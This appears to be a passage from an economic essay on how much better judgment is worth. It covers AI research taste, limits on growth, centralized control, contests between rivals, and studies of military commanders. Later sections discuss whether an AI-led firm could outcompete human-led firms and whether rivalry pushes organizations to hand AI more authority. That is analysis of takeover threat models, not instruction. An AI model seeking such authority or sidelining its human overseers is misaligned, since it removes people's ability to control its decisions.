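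The model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, even far beyond the human range. It defines a superintelligent researcher as one whose lead over the best human, in standard deviations, is twice the best human's lead over the median. If the best human gets 4 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher, the superintelligent one would get 4³, or 64, times as much as the median. If each standard deviation instead added the same amount, the figure would be only 10. The developers have survey answers from 12 people that roughly support a constant factor among human researchers, but these are opinions. According to the 2025 description of the model, many of its parameters are intuitive guesses.

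*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems and 24 human experts designed experiments and interpreted the results. They worked on eight problems in AI research, such as how to train a language model on limited data, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. The study used the best human attempt at each problem as its standard.

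Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is direct evidence that judgment can replace experiments, a possibility that Jones's model of separate tasks leaves out.

The result does not show that Opus 5.5 has better taste than the best human researcher. With about three experts per problem, the best of them was probably about 0.8 standard deviations above the average expert. If taste rises fourfold over three standard deviations, as the AI Futures figures roughly imply, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to another 1.8 standard deviations. That would put Opus 5.5 between 2.5 and 3 standard deviations above the average expert, close to the top of the human range.

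From December 2025, the efficiency of the leading AI systems doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures model and kept Kokotajlo's other parameters, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI will improve equally fast at choosing which problems to study, a skill that *TasteVal* did not test.

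The problems also came with a quick and accurate way to score each attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two AI systems on four of the problems, the systems' efficiency fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the human solutions did either, so this does not show that the experts were more original.

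AI systems could still improve at predicting how experiments will turn out. Repeated runs of the same experiment give slightly different scores, so even the best possible predictions would have some error. The best AI systems had closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess and that minimum. Closing the rest would save more computing time, because researchers don't need to run experiments whose results they can predict.

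*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found weaker evidence of judgment when AI systems had to choose among their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 follow-up experiments and ranked them. Another AI then tried to run all of them. AI judges rated 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the judges' favorites more often than random picks would have, but the study could not show that they were better than the first proposal each model had written down.

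Breadth also matters for self-improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues to calculate when better taste would let AI progress sustain itself. If AI did all the research, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range of one key parameter. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

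### From research to the whole economy

Much faster research in some fields may do little for the economy as a whole. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Software could improve 100 times as fast, but people would still spend much of their income on housing and health care, which might improve little.

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the economy into intelligence and physical work. Intelligence makes better use of physical inputs such as machines, classrooms and nurses. AI could write much better lessons, for example, but a school would still need teachers and classrooms. If intelligence and physical work are complements, adding intelligence alone raises output only towards a ceiling.

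The height of the ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily intelligence can stand in for physical inputs. If σ is below 1 and physical inputs stay fixed, infinite intelligence would raise output to at most

(physical inputs' share of income)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

times its current level. If physical inputs account for half of income, the ceiling changes dramatically with σ:

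| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Highest possible output |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 times today's |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Nobody has measured this figure for intelligence, so Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, taken from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can substitute machines for workers. A small error in this number could raise the ceiling from modest to too high to matter.

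Kording and Marinescu's evidence that returns to intelligence diminish is also indirect. They note that computers and communications technology added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth at their peak. In Denmark, workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. Both facts suggest that cheap information processing raises output slowly, but neither technology made the main decisions. They also note that a study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQ scores were too low. This suggests that IQ tests miss some of what makes a great scientist, not that greater ability stops helping.

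Physical inputs are not fixed either. The capital that American businesses use grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, and judgment helps determine whether new capital consists of useful factories or empty offices. Better decisions could therefore raise the limit that physical inputs place on output, though only as fast as people and robots can build.

### Judgment when tools are cheap

Most studies of human managers predate capable AI, and judgment may be worth more once AI does much of the other work. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be better. Payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action once the facts are known, as when a doctor picks a treatment after a diagnosis.

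In their simplest model, a worker keeps improving a product until they fail to see another way to improve it. If the chance of seeing the next improvement is γ and each one brings a net benefit of *M*, the expected total is

γ*M* / (1 − γ)

The table sets *M* at 1, then adds a tool that raises it to 1.5:

| Chance of seeing the next improvement | Total benefit without the tool | Total benefit with the tool |
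|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 9 | 13.5 |

The tool adds nine times as much for the worker with the best judgment as for the one with the worst. Returns to judgment rise steeply here instead of flattening because every improvement is worth the same. If each improvement were worth a fifth less than the one before, the totals without the tool would be 0.8, 2.2 and 3.2, and a worker who never missed an improvement would reach only 5.

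Agrawal and colleagues expect better tools and payoff judgment to reinforce each other in most cases, but not all. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may put less effort into examining the patient, and if effort falls far enough, good judgment about treatment becomes less valuable. Agrawal and colleagues predict that AI will first narrow the gaps between workers by replacing skill at carrying out tasks, and later widen them as judgment becomes the main difference. They also think better tools may make full automation less attractive, because it requires people to specify their judgments in advance. This would no longer hold if AI's own judgment were superhuman.

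### One decision-maker in control of more

AI could also increase the value of each decision by letting one decision-maker control more. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can use, and process far more of that data than any person could.

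Their model compares a company whose headquarters controls all its branches with one whose local managers control their own. Central control makes branches easier to coordinate, but it gives local managers less reason to invest effort in learning about their customers. If headquarters can handle *K* of *N* similar branches, central control is certain to be better when coordination multiplies the value of managers' efforts by more than

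(*N* / *K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)]

where α is the fraction of that value a manager could produce without headquarters. Take a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.1. If headquarters can handle only 20 cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of managers' efforts by 5.5. If AI lets it handle all 100, a factor of 1.1 is enough.

Companies were centralizing decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell stores when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Local managers still have an advantage where situations are rare, where the important facts never reach a computer, or where the law requires a person to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to become a smaller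 part of the economy as AI improves.

The value of good judgment rises in proportion to how much the decision-maker controls. The executive who added $200 million a year to a firm with $10 billion of assets would add $2 billion a year with the same percentage effect on $100 billion. The gain from wider control differs from the gain from running many copies of an AI, one of Smith's routes, because a single decision-maker can also make the parts work together.

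The harm from bad judgment grows in the same way. Suppose 100 equal firms each have their own decision-maker, and differences in decision-makers' quality change a firm's output with a standard deviation of 10%. The effects of good and bad decision-makers mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the firms' combined output is only about 1% (10% / √100). If one decision-maker ran all 100 firms, it would be the full 10%, and a decision-maker two standard deviations worse than average would reduce combined output by 20%.

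## How much better judgment is worth against a rival

In a contest, only relative performance counts, so a small advantage in judgment can change the result far more than it would change output. A firm that makes a slightly better offer than its rival can win the whole contract, whereas making slightly better products than last year usually raises its earnings only slightly.

Repetition makes a small advantage more decisive. Suppose two sides meet in a series of independent rounds, and whoever wins most of the rounds wins the contest. This is the better side's chance of winning overall:

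| Number of rounds | If it wins each round with probability 52% | If it wins each round with probability 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% |
| 11 | 55% | 63% |
| 101 | 66% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 99.9% |

A factory that raised its share of sound products from 50% to 52% would have only 4% more to sell. In a contest of 101 rounds, the same improvement in the chance of winning each round raises the chance of winning the contest from 50% to 66%, because luck mostly cancels out over many rounds and the difference in skill does not. A company that sets thousands of prices a year is in a long contest like those near the bottom of the table, while one whose future depends on two or three mergers is in a short contest like those near the top, where the result still depends mostly on luck.

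The advantage disappears once the rival matches it. If both sides use the same AI, each again wins half the rounds, even if both decide far better than before. Each may still feel forced to buy the AI, since the side without it would probably lose.

### How much skill can make up for fewer resources

Resources can easily outweigh skill. In a simple model, a side's strength is its resources *R* multiplied by its skill *S*, and its chance of winning a round is its share of the total strength:

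*R*₁*S*₁ / (*R*₁*S*₁ + *R*₂*S*₂)

A side with half its rival's resources needs twice the skill to have an even chance, and a side with a tenth of the resources needs ten times the skill. More rounds magnify a shortage of resources just as they magnify an advantage in skill. A side with equal skill and 10% fewer resources wins 47% of rounds, but only about 30% of contests with 101 rounds.

A twofold difference in skill is large by human standards. If each standard deviation of leader skill multiplied a side's effectiveness in a contest by 1.1, as it multiplied output in the Italian offices Fenizia studied, a side with half its rival's resources would need a leader more than seven standard deviations better to make up the difference.

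Numbers can count for even more in battle. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester described a model in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. An army twice as large inflicts losses twice as fast, and each of its own losses is half as large a share of its force. The smaller army therefore needs four times the skill per soldier to match it.

These calculations assume that rounds are independent, but one cause can decide many of them. If a navy can read its enemy's coded messages, it has an advantage in every battle until the enemy changes the code. When this kind of luck dominates, a side with a 52% chance of winning each of 101 battles has little more than a 52% chance of winning overall.

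Early gains can also compound, as when an army captures a port that helps it win later battles. A side with a 52% chance of winning each round wins a 101-round contest about 66% of the time if every round counts equally, but only about 55% of the time if the first 11 rounds decide the outcome. Compounding helps whichever side leads early, which is often the weaker side when the difference in skill is small.

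A more skilled side can overcome a shortage of resources more reliably by investing better. If a rival starts with twice the resources and grows by 8% a year, a side that grows by 10% a year needs 38 years to catch up, while one that grows by 20% needs less than seven. This also requires that the rival doesn't interfere during that time.

### An AI-led firm against a human with AI advisers

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI for every job, including chief executive. They expect the AI-led firm to have little or no advantage, mainly because the distant future is too unpredictable for a better long-range planner to gain much.

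Barak and Edelman also think a human leader could use most of the good strategies an AI might find. An AI adviser could simulate a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explain its benefit in terms people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive would improve on this arrangement only if its best strategy had no such explanation. The firm would then have to follow the strategy blindly for years, like a chess player who sacrifices a queen because a computer has checked millions of possible replies. They doubt that boards would trust an AI that far, since people disagree even about how good human chief executives are.

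Training an AI to make very long plans may be difficult too. Suppose each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, and the AI gets a reward only if it completes the plan. It would complete a 50-step plan about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so it would rarely get a reward to learn from.

Barak and Edelman's view depends on how much better AI is at the decisions people keep. Suppose an AI runs one firm and a human chief executive runs the other, using the same AI but keeping a fifth of the decisions. If all decisions matter equally, the firms are evenly matched on the other four fifths. If the AI chief executive wins 52% of the rounds that the human decides, the AI-led firm wins 50.4% of all rounds and about 53% of contests with 101 rounds. If it wins 75% of those rounds, it wins 55% of all rounds and 84% of contests. Barak and Edelman are right if the AI's win rate on the decisions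 people keep is close to 52%, but nobody has measured it.

One reply is that the advisers may end up deciding. A chief executive who accepts nearly every recommendation is only nominally in charge, so the contest is really between two AI systems. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a much stronger AI, appeared in 2017, presumably because the human partners no longer helped. Hurricane forecasters who could consult DeepMind's model also did worse on average than the model alone. If the two firms are evenly matched, the reason might therefore be that the human leader has stopped contributing, so the result wouldn't show that human judgment can compete with AI.

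A firm could also gain an advantage by acting faster. Suppose business opportunities last six hours on average and are equally likely to vanish at any moment. A firm that acts after an hour catches 85% of them, and one that waits a day for its chief executive's approval catches 2%. If opportunities last 60 days on average, a firm that waits a day misses less than 2% of them. A human leader can let AI make fast, routine decisions, such as trades in financial markets. Requiring human approval is a serious handicap mainly when a decision is both too important to delegate and too urgent to wait, as in some military crises.

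Another reply is that an AI may not need long plans. It could win through a series of short projects, such as designing a better product or breaking into a rival's computers. Barak and Edelman expect people to have their own AI for such work, including tools for writing software with mathematically proven security. This defense works only if people's tools are about as good as the AI's and people use them in time. Human-led firms may also have an advantage if customers, regulators and allies are more willing to trust them.

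### Evidence on military commanders

Researchers have rarely measured how much individual commanders affect battles. Kılıç (2024, *Assessing the Role of Military Leaders’ Attributes in Military Effectiveness*) calls the influence of leaders' attributes on wars "notably underexplored". The military historian Cathal Nolan concludes that generals matter far less than most people think (Nolan 2019, *Do Generals Matter?*), but the best statistical evidence is about captains.

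Voth and Xu (2019), in *Patronage for Productivity*, studied 5,848 British naval officers from 1690 to 1849. Their data include 172 fights between single ships, which usually began with a chance encounter, so officers had little choice of opponent. The British captured or sank the enemy ship in 115 fights and lost their own in 16. The other 41 had no clear result.

Some captains were promoted while a relative, often a distant one, held one of the navy's two top posts. These captains were 23 percentage points more likely to win a battle than other captains, and the gap barely changed after accounting for both ships' guns. The admirals seem to have known which of their relatives would make good captains, because relatives they passed over but other admirals later promoted did worse.

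The well-connected captains won more often because fewer of their fights were inconclusive, not because they lost less often. Voth and Xu attribute this to "fighting spirit", a willingness to keep fighting and to chase an enemy that tried to escape. Knowing when to keep fighting takes judgment, but courage and ambition may explain much of the difference. These fights were mostly between ships of similar size, so they don't show whether a better captain could overcome a much stronger enemy.

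The navy as a whole did beat stronger enemies. In battles between groups of ships, British officers fought on average with less than two thirds as many ships and guns as the enemy. Even so, an officer's ship captured an enemy ship in almost 14% of cases and fell to the enemy in only 2%. In the simple model, a side with two thirds of the resources needs 1.5 times the skill just to match its enemy. Much of the British advantage probably came from experienced crews, prize money and rules that forced captains to fight. Voth and Xu's *Legacy on Deck* finds that sons of naval officers captured a third more enemy ships than other officers, which suggests that some of the skill passed from father to son.

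The American Civil War provides a larger sample but a less direct measure of success. In *Frontline Leadership*, Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025) used records of 2.2 million Union soldiers, who served in companies of about 100 men, each led by a captain. They rated captains by how few of their soldiers deserted in weeks without fighting, then examined desertion in 19 major battles. On the main day of a battle, a soldier had a 3.9% chance of deserting, and a captain one standard deviation better lowered that chance by 1.6 percentage points.

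That is a 41% reduction in desertion, but it leaves a company of 100 with fewer than two extra soldiers. The benefit could be larger if desertion spreads panic. When Ferrara and colleagues looked only at changes of captain caused by deaths in the previous battle, an improvement in leadership reduced desertion by about 7%. Better captains were more likely to die in battle, which suggests they led by example. An AI could not inspire soldiers this way, because it would not share their danger.

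*What makes Effective Leaders?* (Dippel and Ferrara, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that captains affected cohesion more than any other officers. Like the Italian office managers, captains dealt directly with the people whose behavior they were trying to change. Generals make larger strategic choices, but desertion rates may not reflect how good those choices are.

Evidence on generals is harder to interpret. Wagstaff (2017), in *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates*, describes research with Dan Reiter on American and German divisions from 1941 to 1945. Divisions improved after their armies removed a general for poor performance. Some of these divisions would probably have improved anyway, because their poor performance was partly bad luck.

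A single bad decision can lose a battle. Wagstaff gives the example of General James Abercrombie, who outnumbered the French about five to one at Fort Ticonderoga but ordered a frontal assault on their fortifications without artillery support. The British suffered a massive defeat. A more cautious commander might have won by waiting for the artillery, and that decision would not have required superhuman judgment.

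Sport offers more repeated contests than war, and the coaches in Berry and Fowler's study clearly affected wins, but sports teams compete under fixed rules and with fairly similar resources. Overall, the evidence shows that leaders within the human range of ability can change the results of contests. There is too little of it to estimate how often a much better strategist would beat a stronger rival.

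### How authority and resources limit an AI's advantage

Leaders tend to have the largest effects where they are freest to act, as Jones and Olken's results for autocrats suggest. In the Royal Navy, well-connected officers did no better than others until promotion gave them larger ships and more independence. Wagstaff reports that terrorist leaders matter more in groups with weaker institutions.

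An AI's effect on a contest would likewise depend on how many decisions it controlled. Suppose an AI wins 60% of rounds against a human rival with equal resources. Its own side lets it make only some of the decisions, and a person as good as the rival makes the rest:

| Share of decisions the AI makes | Rounds its side wins | Chance of winning a 101-round contest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
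| 20% | 52% | 66% |
| 50% | 55% | 84% |
| All | 60% | 98% |

An AI that makes half the decisions provides about 70% of the gain it would provide by making all of them. An organization could therefore leave many decisions to people and still get most of the benefit, provided those decisions were no more important than the rest. If people kept the few decisions that determined the outcome, the AI would add much less.

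Rivalry could push organizations to give AI more authority than they otherwise would. AI leaders argued about this in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills 2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had said fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary if adversaries deploy them first. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

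An AI with full authority would still need enough resources to beat its rival. In the simple model, an AI that wins 60% of rounds when resources are equal has 1.5 times its rival's skill. With half the rival's resources, it would win only 43% of rounds, and its chance of winning a 101-round contest would fall from 98% to 7%.
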